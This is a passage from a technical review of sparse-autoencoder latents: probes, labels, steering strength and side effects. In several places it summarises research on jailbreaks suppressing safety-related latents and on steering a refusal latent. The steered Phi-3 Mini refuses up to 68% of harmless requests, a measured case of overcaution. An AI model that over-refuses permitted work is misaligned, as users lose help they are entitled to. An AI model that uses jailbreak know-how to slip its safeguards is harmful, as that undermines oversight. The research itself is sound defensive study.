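Sometimes an irrelevant cue really does distinguish the datasets. In an early version of their data, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best latents for separating harmless from harmful requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the tests described above. This helped the dense probe too, so the accuracy comparison doesn't reflect the latents' role in improving the data. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with dense probes alone, unless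 they had read through the data by hand.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. A latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82, because the machine-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could also find the flaw without an SAE, by running the dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and seeing that it scored highest on punctuation. Latents still save some work, since public sites already list the passages that activate them most, and they can separate several cues that a dense probe merges into one direction.

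Latents can also help find wrong labels in a dataset. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it didn't match the label looked ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% may be the models' mistakes.

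The single latent, a probe on 128 latents and a dense probe were about equally accurate overall when the vote was taken as correct. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent did best and the dense probe worst, so the latent must have done worse than the dense probe on the correctly labelled sentences. A classifier with one input is too simple to learn many of the labels' mistakes, but it also learns less from the correct labels. The dense probe could also identify suspicious labels, through the sentences where its prediction differed from the label.

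Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool for this kind of search. For each latent, it counts how the classifier handled the texts on which the latent fires. A user can then ask, for example, which latents fire most often on science articles that the classifier misclassifies as business. Because the ranking uses percentages, a latent that fires on only a few texts can reach the top by chance. Five doctoral students who tried the tool generally liked it, but they often couldn't tell from the short snippets it displayed whether the classifier or the official label was wrong. Some also found latents with no clear meaning.

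Labels can also influence how a classifier learns. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, keep the dense probe and use latents only to mark what it should ignore. When diagnosing a disease from a patient's record, for example, the hospital's name or the appointment date may predict the diagnosis in the training data but mislead elsewhere. Wu, Yu and colleagues fine-tune an SAE on the task's texts, then use a language model with written guidelines to identify irrelevant or otherwise unintended latents from their top passages. While training the classifier, they penalize similarity between its weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of each unintended latent.

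The penalty works because moving an activation by $a\,\mathbf{d}_i$ changes the classifier's score by $a\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, which is zero when $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are perpendicular. Deleting the unwanted latent from a list of inputs would be weaker, because related inputs can carry the same information. For example, a first name can reveal the gender that someone deleted from a job application. The penalty doesn't fully solve this either, since a first name may have its own direction that the language model didn't flag.

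Wu, Yu and colleagues report that the method made classifiers generalize better in detecting toxic requests, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and diagnosing disease. The latents only need to identify directions that a dense probe should avoid, so the method can work even if they classify worse than the probe. But it depends on the language model's judgement of each latent. If the model had judged the Italian latent by its label, the method would have trained a classifier for Italian places to ignore one of the best cues available.

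## Why can a label predict when a latent fires but not what it does?

The effect of steering depends on what the rest of the model does with a latent's decoder direction, and a label based on the text that activates the latent contains little information about that. Arad and colleagues scored latents separately on their relation to the input text and their effect on the output, and found that few score well on both. Guo and colleagues showed that the problem is partly logical, because records of activations and outputs on natural text generally can't determine what an edit to the activations will do.

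### Input and output scores

Both of Arad and colleagues' scores start from a latent's logit-lens list, $L_i$, which contains the 20 tokens that its decoder direction favours most. For the input score, they took 20 to 100 sentences on which the latent fires strongly and recorded the token with the highest activation in each. If $T_i$ is the set of those tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear on the list:

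$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|T_i \cap L_i|}{|T_i|}$$

For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the latent's activation by ten times that of the most active latent. They then found the highest-ranked token from the list among the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the score is

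$$S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The models in the study, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is 0.996 even for a token ranked 1,000th. In practice, the output score is therefore the probability that steering adds to the most likely token on the list.

One latent in layer 8 has a list of variants of "primary". It fires on that word, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it moderately while the model continued "She saw", the model wrote about a teacher. When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has a list of variants of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it was amplified by a suitable amount, the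 model wrote about a girl in a crowd with messy hair, but when it was amplified too much, the model repeated "hair".

Representing the current word helps a language model predict the next token. The "primary" latent, for example, can help it predict "school", which often follows "primary". The label "the word primary" correctly describes the input that makes the latent fire, but steering with the latent would not make the model write "primary".

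Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of both models. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, it was the other way round, and in between both scores were low. A few latents scored high on both, but they often promoted a word that goes with the label instead of the label itself. For example, amplifying a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

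Dropping latents with low output scores improved steering. Without the filter, the steered texts averaged 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents and raised the average by about 0.4, and a threshold of 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Dropping the same number at random didn't help. The test is somewhat circular, since the filter and the measure of success use the same list of tokens, but filtering also raised scores on AxBench, where a judge model grades the text.

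### Steering words and steering behaviour

Under Arad and colleagues' pattern, latents as early as layer 8 of 32 should have output scores near zero. This seems to conflict with the jailbreak experiment, in which Wu and colleagues could steer with mutual-information labels at layer 8 but not at layers 16 or 24.

However, Arad and colleagues looked for particular words in the output, whereas Wu and colleagues looked at whether the model complied with a harmful request. A refusal needn't contain any word from the label of the latent that caused it. After an edit at layer 8, 24 layers can still respond to the change, so a latent that detects danger could affect whether the model refuses even if its output score is zero. A latent in a late layer can promote its words directly, but few layers remain in which the edit could change anything else.

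The latents in Assogba and colleagues' jailbreak defence fit this explanation. All of the top 25 in Llama-3.1-8B became less active when a jailbreak surrounded the harmful request, and only six fired on any of the jailbroken training examples. Steering may therefore work by restoring information that the jailbreak suppressed. One of the 25 seems to fire on musicians and stories about them, so few people would choose it from a list of labels to make a model refuse. However, many of the passages that activate it most also mention danger or other sensitive subjects.

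Still, nobody has tested this explanation on Wu and colleagues' latents, and the difference could also come from their use of one steering strength at every layer. A reasonable first test would be to compute those latents' output scores, then steer separately with the high-scoring and low-scoring ones.

### What activations and outputs leave open

Suppose a model's output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, is a function $F(\mathbf{x})$ of the activation $\mathbf{x}$. Running the model on natural text gives the value of $F$ only at the activations that such text produces.

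For example, suppose that activations have two coordinates and that there are two prompts. One has the activation $(1,0)$ and the output 2, and the other has the activation $(3,0)$ and the output 6. The function $F(\mathbf{x}) = 2x_1$ fits these data, but so does

$$F_t(\mathbf{x}) = 2x_1 + t\,x_2$$

for any number $t$, because $x_2$ is zero on both prompts. Now steer the model by adding $(0,1)$ to the activation. The output changes by $t$, which could be 5, −5 or 0, and no calculation on the two prompts can show which. Adding $(1,0)$ would be safer, since the output then changes by 2 under every one of these functions.

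Guo and colleagues proved a general version. Let $V$ be the span of all differences between observed activations. If the average edit isn't in $V$, its first-order effect (the effect predicted from the slope of $F$ at the starting point) could be any real number without changing the data. The proof adds to $F$ a linear function that is zero on $V$ and has a nonzero slope along the edit, like $t\,x_2$ in the example. Requiring $F$ to be smooth doesn't rule this out, because adding a linear function doesn't change the curvature of $F$.

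The result covers every score computed only from activations and outputs on natural text, including correlations, differences of means, probe weights and mutual information from firing counts. A latent fires on the same baseball texts whether the later layers compute $F$ or $F_t$, so its score is the same under both. The class names that people attach to the texts add no information about the later layers. Neither does a label based on top passages, which may name what *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) calls an "activation regime" rather than a "causal axis".

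How often the proposition applies depends on the amount of data. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most 11 prompts in a group. Each group therefore covered at most ten directions out of thousands, so nearly all of a typical steering edit unsurprisingly lay outside them. Activations from millions of tokens might cover every direction, and then this proof would no longer apply. But a dataset of any size includes the model's outputs only for activations within the natural range, and people often steer at several times a latent's normal maximum.

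### Three reasons a probe mispredicts an edit

Researchers who have the model's weights can do better than infer $F$ from examples, because they can compute its gradient, $\nabla F$, which gives the slope of the output in every direction. Guo and colleagues define the "intervention attribution" of an edit $\Delta(\mathbf{x})$ as

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(\mathbf{x})\cdot\nabla F(\mathbf{x})\big]$$

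where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. It takes one backward pass per prompt, the same calculation that training uses to find gradients.

They compare this with the prediction from a linear probe, which fits the output to a latent's score across prompts and multiplies the resulting slope by the average edit. The gap between the two predictions splits exactly into three terms:

- **The Stein residual** is the error from using a slope fitted across prompts in place of the model's average local slope. The two can differ when the output is a curved function of the activation.
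- **The omitted-variable term** arises because many things change together across natural prompts, while an edit changes only one of them. The other things may be at different token positions. If a latent fires only early in the prompt and the probe reads only the last token, the probe predicts that ablating the latent will have no effect.
- **The edit-gradient covariance** matters for ablation, which removes more from prompts where the latent is more active. The model may also be unusually sensitive on those prompts. Steering with a fixed vector makes the same edit everywhere, so this term is then zero.

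Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The table adds the change that the edit would really cause, averaged over prompts.

| Source of the gap | Example | Probe | Gradient | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | $x$ is −1 or 1, the output is $x^3$, and the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the output is $x_2$, and the edit adds 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
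| Edit-gradient covariance | $x$ is 0 or 2, the output is $x^2/4$, and the edit sets $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe is right and the gradient is wrong by a factor of two, because the gradient measures the slope at the starting point and the slope shrinks as the edit proceeds. An attribution is therefore also an approximation and needs to be tested against real edits.

### How well gradients predict real edits

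Guo and colleagues ran such tests on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks including naming capitals, finding antonyms and simple arithmetic. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method selected 39 latents and ranked them by importance. Ablating the top latent barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. The gradient approximately predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis, using a rule that required gradients to do better, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

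The overall results are stronger evidence. Among ablations that had any effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Probes did so in only 17 to 35%. The probes scored below 50% mainly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no change for about a third of the selected latents with a noticeable attribution. Almost none of these latents fired on the last token, which was the only one the probe read.

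Probes also overestimated effects. For steering, the attribution was typically only 3 to 5% of the size of the probe's coefficient, and for small steps the real effect matched the attribution almost exactly. When Guo and colleagues steered each latent by its maximum observed activation, the attribution still had the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times the maximum, it was off by more than half in most cases. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used ten times the maximum, so a gradient computed on unedited text might have predicted its effect poorly.

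Gradients can also help to choose latents. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked which ranking put the latent with the largest steering effect first. Gradient-based attribution did so in 16 cases, the statistical ranking in three and the probe coefficient in one. However, attribution measures a latent's effect on one output chosen in advance, such as the log-probability of "Turkish". It doesn't supply a name for the latent, and researchers with a broad aim such as "refuse harmful requests" must first find a number to represent the behaviour.

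### Does the word score escape the argument?

The mutual-information score for words uses the model's output embeddings rather than activations and outputs, so Guo and colleagues' proposition doesn't apply to it. Those embeddings are part of the computation that turns an edit into a prediction, but the score leaves out all the layers between the latent and the output.

A short calculation shows what this omits. Suppose someone adds a small multiple $\alpha$ of the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the residual stream at one token. The outputs of the later layers may change in response. Write $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{d}_i$ for the total change in those layers' outputs per unit of steering. Ignoring the final rescaling step, the score that the model gives to word $w$ changes by about

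$$\alpha\,\mathbf{u}_w\cdot\mathbf{d}_i \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbf{u}_w\cdot\mathbf{R}\mathbf{d}_i$$

The logit lens and the mutual-information score use only the dot product in the first term. After the last layer, $\mathbf{R}$ is zero, so the first term is the whole effect. At layer 8 of 32, the 24 later layers can strengthen, cancel or reverse its effect. For example, the first term for the "primary" latent favours "primary", but the later layers turn the edit into "school".

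Correcting for words that point to many latents doesn't fix this, because the correction uses the same dot products. A gradient includes both terms, so one could replace $\mathbf{u}_w\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ with the average gradient of each word's score along $\mathbf{d}_i$ and then apply the mutual-information formula as before. This would need text and more computation, and the result would hold only for fairly small edits.

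### Do SAEs with better labels steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared 90 SAEs trained on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a judge model describe each latent from examples, then use that description to predict which new passages would activate the latent. To measure steering, they took 100 latents from each SAE and scored the steered text with AxBench's method, which combines ratings for the concept, fluency and following the instruction into a score of up to 2.

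Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings of SAEs was 0.298. This measure is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none, so the SAE with the more interpretable latents also steered better in about 65% of the pairs.

The link was clearest among very sparse SAEs. The correlation was 0.54 for those with about 50 active latents per token, but −0.22 at 520 and −0.05 at 820. The average across the six levels was 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. Some of the overall correlation may therefore exist because sparser SAEs do better on both measures.

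All of these figures compare whole SAEs. An SAE whose latents have accurate labels on average might also steer well on average, even if its most accurately labelled latents steered worst. The study therefore doesn't directly show whether a user choosing one latent from a catalogue should expect a more accurately labelled one to steer better.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a way of choosing latents that uses no label at all. It starts from the model's confidence in its $k$ likeliest next tokens:

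$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k}\log p_j$$

Delta Token Confidence, $\Delta C_k$, is the change in token confidence when a latent is amplified. Latents are ranked by the absolute value of this change. The table gives the average steering scores.

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
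| Chosen by Delta Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues' ICLR 2026 abstract reports an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score. The scores in the table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, so the 52.5% may be an average of the percentage improvements for individual SAEs. The comparison may also favour the new method, because Wang and colleagues split the ranked latents into tiers, tested groups of them for steering and kept the best group for each SAE. Selecting the best group would make some lucky results look like gains.

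Delta Token Confidence can identify latents that have a large effect on the next token, but not what that effect is. A latent that makes the model confidently repeat one word would also rank high. The user still needs a label that describes the output, or has to read some steered text.

Wang and colleagues also report that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after this selection. However, their second analysis correlates interpretability with each SAE's percentage improvement, not with its steering score after selection. An SAE that already steered well has less room to improve in percentage terms. The correlation of −0.07 shows that more interpretable SAEs don't gain more from selection, but they could still steer better than the others afterwards.

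### Labels that describe the output

One remedy is to write labels from a latent's effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to do this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. In VocabProj, GPT-4o mini writes a label from the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest logit-lens scores. In TokenChange, they amplify the latent on 32 random passages, and GPT-4o mini labels it from the tokens whose scores change most. Because TokenChange runs the model, it includes the effect of the later layers.

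Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label in two ways. To test whether it predicted when the latent fires, they had another language model use the label to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passed if the first group had higher activations on average. To test whether it described what the latent does, they amplified the latent while the model wrote text. A judge read this text alongside two sets of text from random latents and had to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

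Ordinary activation-based labels usually did better than VocabProj and TokenChange labels on the input test and worse on the output test. In the output test on residual stream latents in Gemma-2-2B, the judge picked the right text for 49% of activation-based labels, 57% of VocabProj labels and 55% of TokenChange labels. Combining all three methods gave the best results on both tests for most kinds of latent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is quite noisy, and even the best labels failed it for about a third of the residual stream latents.

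Combining two partial labels can produce a more accurate one. For example, one latent fires mainly on text about business and competition, and amplifying it promotes the concept of war. Together, these two observations suggest a latent for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared activation-based and VocabProj labels for 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 latents. For 23, they described different aspects of one concept, and for another 23, the VocabProj label was more general. For the remaining 13, the labels had no clear connection.

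Output-based labels can also help find prompts that activate latents that never fire on a test corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used words from these labels to find prompts that activated 62% of the apparently dead residual stream latents they tried. This makes it more plausible that some of the 61% of latents that were inactive in Wu and colleagues' validation text had real meanings. But most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and a single token, unlike normal text, so activating a latent this way doesn't prove that it has a role in ordinary use.

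*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) had proposed intervention scoring, which rates a label by how well it describes the effect of editing the latent. The method cuts each prompt at the first token where the latent fires and steers from there. It adjusts the steering strength until the model's predictions differ from normal by a set amount, so that a latent doesn't score better because the edit was stronger. Arad and colleagues report that ratings based on inputs had a weak negative correlation with this score, meaning that labels that predicted firing well were, if anything, slightly worse at describing effects.

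*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* applies a similar idea to images. The researchers give a model an empty image, amplify one latent in the part that processes images, and ask the model what it sees.

A label generated from a latent's decoder direction can also describe the input that makes the latent fire. The language model in *SAEVerbalizer*, for example, learned from Neuronpedia's activation-based labels. With 12,000 training examples, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's best ones for 49% of latents at layer 16 of a 27-billion-parameter model and for 20% at layer 53. The drop might be because late decoder directions represent outputs that the activation-based labels don't mention, or equally because a direction that enters the model at layer 53 passes through fewer layers that could turn it into words.

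### Reading both sides from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, produce separate word lists for a latent's input and output without running any text through the model. They compare the encoder with the model's input embeddings to find tokens that should activate the latent, and the decoder with the output embeddings to find tokens that it should promote. They call a list coherent if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and if a few tokens match the latent much more strongly than the rest.

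In the Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of latents had a coherent output list. The share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, coherent input lists were common in the first layers and rare after the first third of the network, while coherent output lists were almost absent at first and reached more than 50% in the last layer. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the embeddings, which Gemma 2 shares between input and output and Llama-3.1-8B keeps separate. With shared embeddings, a logit-lens list for an early latent can show the words that the latent detects.

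Arad and colleagues studied only Gemma 2 and based both scores on the logit lens, so their layer pattern may not generalize to models with separate input and output embeddings. In such a model, an early latent could detect a word perfectly and still have a low input score, because the logit lens would list the wrong tokens.

It also raises a doubt about Wu and colleagues' labels. Mistral-7B, like Llama, has separate input and output embeddings, and Wu and colleagues used the output embeddings to find words for latents at layer 8. In Llama, fewer than 1% of latents at layer 11 had a coherent list of either kind. But Liu and Deng's test is strict about spelling, so a list of related words such as "crime" and "detective" could fail even if it describes the latent well. One could easily check whether a different list fits such latents better by applying the mutual-information formula to the encoder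 and the input embeddings.

To check the output lists, Liu and Deng ablated latents with coherent lists and measured the change in the score of each latent's top token. In 88 to 100% of pairs, the change was larger than for a comparison latent of similar size. They measured only the size of the change, so the result doesn't show whether the latents promote or suppress their words.

Some latents may have no suitable word label. A layer uses attention to copy information from one token position to another, and Liu and Deng found latents whose decoder directions strongly affect where the next layer attends. Ablating these latents typically changed the relevant attention at least nine times as much as ablating comparison latents did. A latent like this can have a definite function, such as making later tokens attend to a position, without favouring any particular word.

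## When does steering a single latent fail?

Latents with low output scores are poor choices for steering because amplifying them doesn't make the model use the words in their labels. But a latent with a clear effect on the output can still be hard to steer with. Strong edits damage the model's other abilities, and a latent's effect can change with the strength of the edit. Suppressing a latent may do nothing because other latents compensate, or because it covers only part of its concept. Common automatic checks also miss some kinds of broken text, so a failed edit can look like a success.

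### The usable range of strengths

In May 2024, the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration suggested that a good label was enough to predict the effect of steering with a latent. That October, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues tested this quantitatively in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*. They chose 29 latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, most related to social bias or politics, and steered with each at nine strengths between −20 and 20.

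Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was highest between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. Results on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, were similar. The usable range was the same for all 29 latents, which suggests that the damage depended more on the size of the edit than on the concept.

In an example from the study's *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (2024), the model had to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, some of its endings used "he" and others "she". With a latent labelled "gender bias awareness" at strength 5, it wrote "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At strength 12, it ignored the sentence and wrote about the lack of men in elementary school teaching.

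Steering had side effects even within the usable range. Raising the same latent from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10%, so someone who amplified it to reduce bias would have increased it. The label names a topic and doesn't indicate whether more of the latent makes answers more or less biased. Age bias also rose by 13%, although the latent doesn't necessarily fire on text about age. Steering a latent for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering one specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

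Some latents did better. For example, steering with the one labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced bias scores in all nine categories of the test without lowering test accuracy.

Prompts can also affect unrelated topics. When Durmus and colleagues gave the unsteered model one of five descriptions of a person's views on abortion, the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%. The model may have learned that opinions on the two subjects tend to go together, in which case better latents wouldn't remove the side effect. Durmus and colleagues studied only 29 latents out of millions, and they estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, so small differences could be noise.

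### Damage to unrelated abilities

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make the open model Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They chose a latent to steer without relying on labels. When the model refused to write a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, fewer than 100 latents fired on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped the activations of candidates from this group to 12 and kept the latent that most reliably increased refusals on a sample of 250 prompts.

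The table compares two clamp values with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. The first and third rows come from WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless requests. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
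| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The steered model refused more harmless requests, which isn't surprising. The drop in its mathematics performance is harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers. The model attempted the questions and got them wrong. On MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, it chose answer C far more often than any other.

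Steering a latent unrelated to refusal can also reduce accuracy. A latent for Western philosophy, which O'Brien and colleagues found in the same way, sometimes reduced it even more than the refusal latent did. With the philosophy latent amplified, the model attributed the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to Alan Turing. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering a refusal latent raised refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 80% but lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%.

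There may be no clamp value at which steering Phi-3 Mini's refusal latent is both useful and harmless. In early trials, the model's text usually began to change only at clamp values above 10, and at 10 its MMLU accuracy had already fallen by ten points. The SAE had only 24,576 latents, and a larger one might contain a more precise latent for refusal. Another option is to steer only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious, which would avoid steering on ordinary questions.

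### Predicting side effects in advance

Measuring the side effects of steering every latent would be slow, so it would help to predict which latents are likely to have few. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to do this from properties that can be measured without steering, including how close a latent's decoder direction is to those of other latents, how often the latent fires together with them, and how strongly its direction directly affects the output scores.

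To check the predictions, Duan steered with 300 latents in each of four models and measured two things. The first, stability, is how consistent the effect is across texts. If $\Delta_c$ is the change in the output scores on text $c$, and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change over $n$ texts, then

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} \left|\cos(\Delta_c, \bar{\Delta})\right|$$

A value of 1 means steering always changes the scores along the same line. The second measure, collateral, is the number of latents in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

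Duan then used the prediction model to rank latents it had not seen, and compared those predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy. In Llama-3.1-8B, the clean group had about a quarter less collateral (0.209 against 0.281), but its stability was no better. In Pythia-70M, the clean group was more stable but had no less collateral, and in GPT-2 it was better on both measures. The benefit in Gemma-2-2B was tiny, with collateral of 0.433 against 0.450.

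The most useful predictor also differed between models. In GPT-2 it was how crowded a latent's neighbourhood is, whereas for collateral in Llama it was the direct effect on the output scores. Someone with a new model would therefore have to steer with a few hundred latents first to fit the predictions. The predictions may not hold for strong edits either. Duan added each decoder direction once, at a single token, and in GPT-2 the advantage in collateral already shrank when the strength doubled. Nobody has checked whether steering with latents that have low collateral on this measure also preserves a model's mathematical ability.

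### A label that fits only one strength

Researchers often check a label by steering at one strength and looking for the expected effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, give an example where this would mislead. The latent, from Qwen3-1.7B, is labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fires strongly on answers that begin with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label described the latent's effect, amplifying the latent should produce more disclaimers.

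They asked the model eight questions about its identity, 12 times each, at five strengths. The vector they edited is typically about 1,600 long, so a strength of 500 is nearly a third of its length. In the table, vocabulary diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, relative to unsteered text. An output is "intact" if it repeats no five-word sequence and at least 60% of its words are different.

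| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Vocabulary diversity | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Intact outputs | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Steering in either direction made disclaimers rarer. At a strength of 500, the model often adopted a contemplative voice instead. When asked whether it was sentient, it wrote that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of the 96 outputs on Qwen were intact, and most of the others repeated the same phrases.

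The switch was much cleaner on Gemma-2-2B. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed a similar latent at −200, the share of answers written as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. Vocabulary diversity was 0.98, and 89% of the outputs were intact. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, as expected from the label, but nothing in the label suggested the new voice. The researchers describe the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer, although 22 of the 36 outputs contained both.

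A better label might have predicted the contemplative voice on Qwen. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave four of the latent's strongest texts to Claude Opus 4.7 without context, and it labelled them as introspective reflection on personal thoughts, without mentioning disclaimers. Amplifying introspection could easily produce a contemplative voice. The latent may therefore simply have been mislabelled, and steering at several strengths exposed the error.

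It is also unclear how common such switches are. An automatic search through 50 Qwen latents flagged one, but its outputs were strings of repeated words. The search had little chance of finding a clean case, because steering strengths high enough to change the voice of Qwen's text were usually also high enough to make the text break down.

### When other latents compensate

Suppressing a latent can have no effect even if the model relies on it, because the model may have backup routes, as Lamsiyah and colleagues warn. Suppose an output depends on the largest of three activations, and all three equal 1. Ablating any one leaves the maximum at 1, so someone who tested them separately would conclude that none matters. Ablating all three reduces the maximum to 0.

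Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested steering on Qwen with three latents, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". They used six prompts: three introspective questions, a request for a tomato soup recipe, and questions about car engines and flat tyres. At a strength of −500, suppressing one latent left the practical answers intact. Suppressing all three sometimes kept the format of an answer but replaced its content with invented codes, as in a soup recipe that listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

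Three edits together are also a bigger push than one. From the dot products between the three directions, which each have length 1, the length of their sum is

$$\lVert \mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2+\mathbf{d}_3\rVert = \sqrt{3+2(-0.018+0.236+0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

The combined edit therefore has a length of about 955. The table compares it with other edits of about the same length. "Looping" is the share of outputs that an automatic detector flagged as repetitive or too short.

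| Edit | Outputs with invented codes | Looping | Vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three latents | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| "Philosophy of mind" alone | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions, one at a time | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five sets of three unrelated latents | 0 of 360 | 8.3–54.2% | 0.30–1.17 |

A push of this size in a random direction doesn't usually produce invented codes. The counts probably understate the difference between the latents and random directions, because three of the six flagged outputs contained only ordinary abbreviations or brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)". On the soup recipe alone, the counts were 4 of 12 for the three latents and 2 of 400 for random directions.

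However, the random edits used as a control still reduced the model's vocabulary diversity by about a third and caused more looping than the three latents did. In Lin and colleagues' jailbreak test, a random vector produced most of the benefit. The control doesn't show that the effect requires three latents, which depends on the comparison with one latent at the same total strength. The 95% confidence intervals for those two rates overlap slightly, and all the outputs came from the same six prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing one latent at matched strength reduced vocabulary diversity as much as suppressing three.

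Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the model needs at least one of the three latents to write meaningful content. Their edit doesn't test this directly, because it subtracts 500 times each direction at every token, whether or not the latent is active. They had selected the latents for being more active on introspective answers than on practical ones, so there was probably little latent activity to remove when the model wrote a soup recipe. The edit may instead have pushed the activations far in the opposite direction. The unrelated latents were active on the practical prompts, so they also differed from the original three in this way. Setting all three latents to zero would be a more direct test.

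A successful edit can also mislead us about how a model normally arrives at its answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which an edit changed a model's answer through a previously inactive route.

### Splitting and absorption

An SAE may divide a concept among several narrower latents, which is called *splitting*. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents in Gemma-2-2B that represent a word's first letter. In one SAE they found two for the letter L, one for lower case and one for upper case. Steering with only one of them would use half the concept, but both are easy to find and label.

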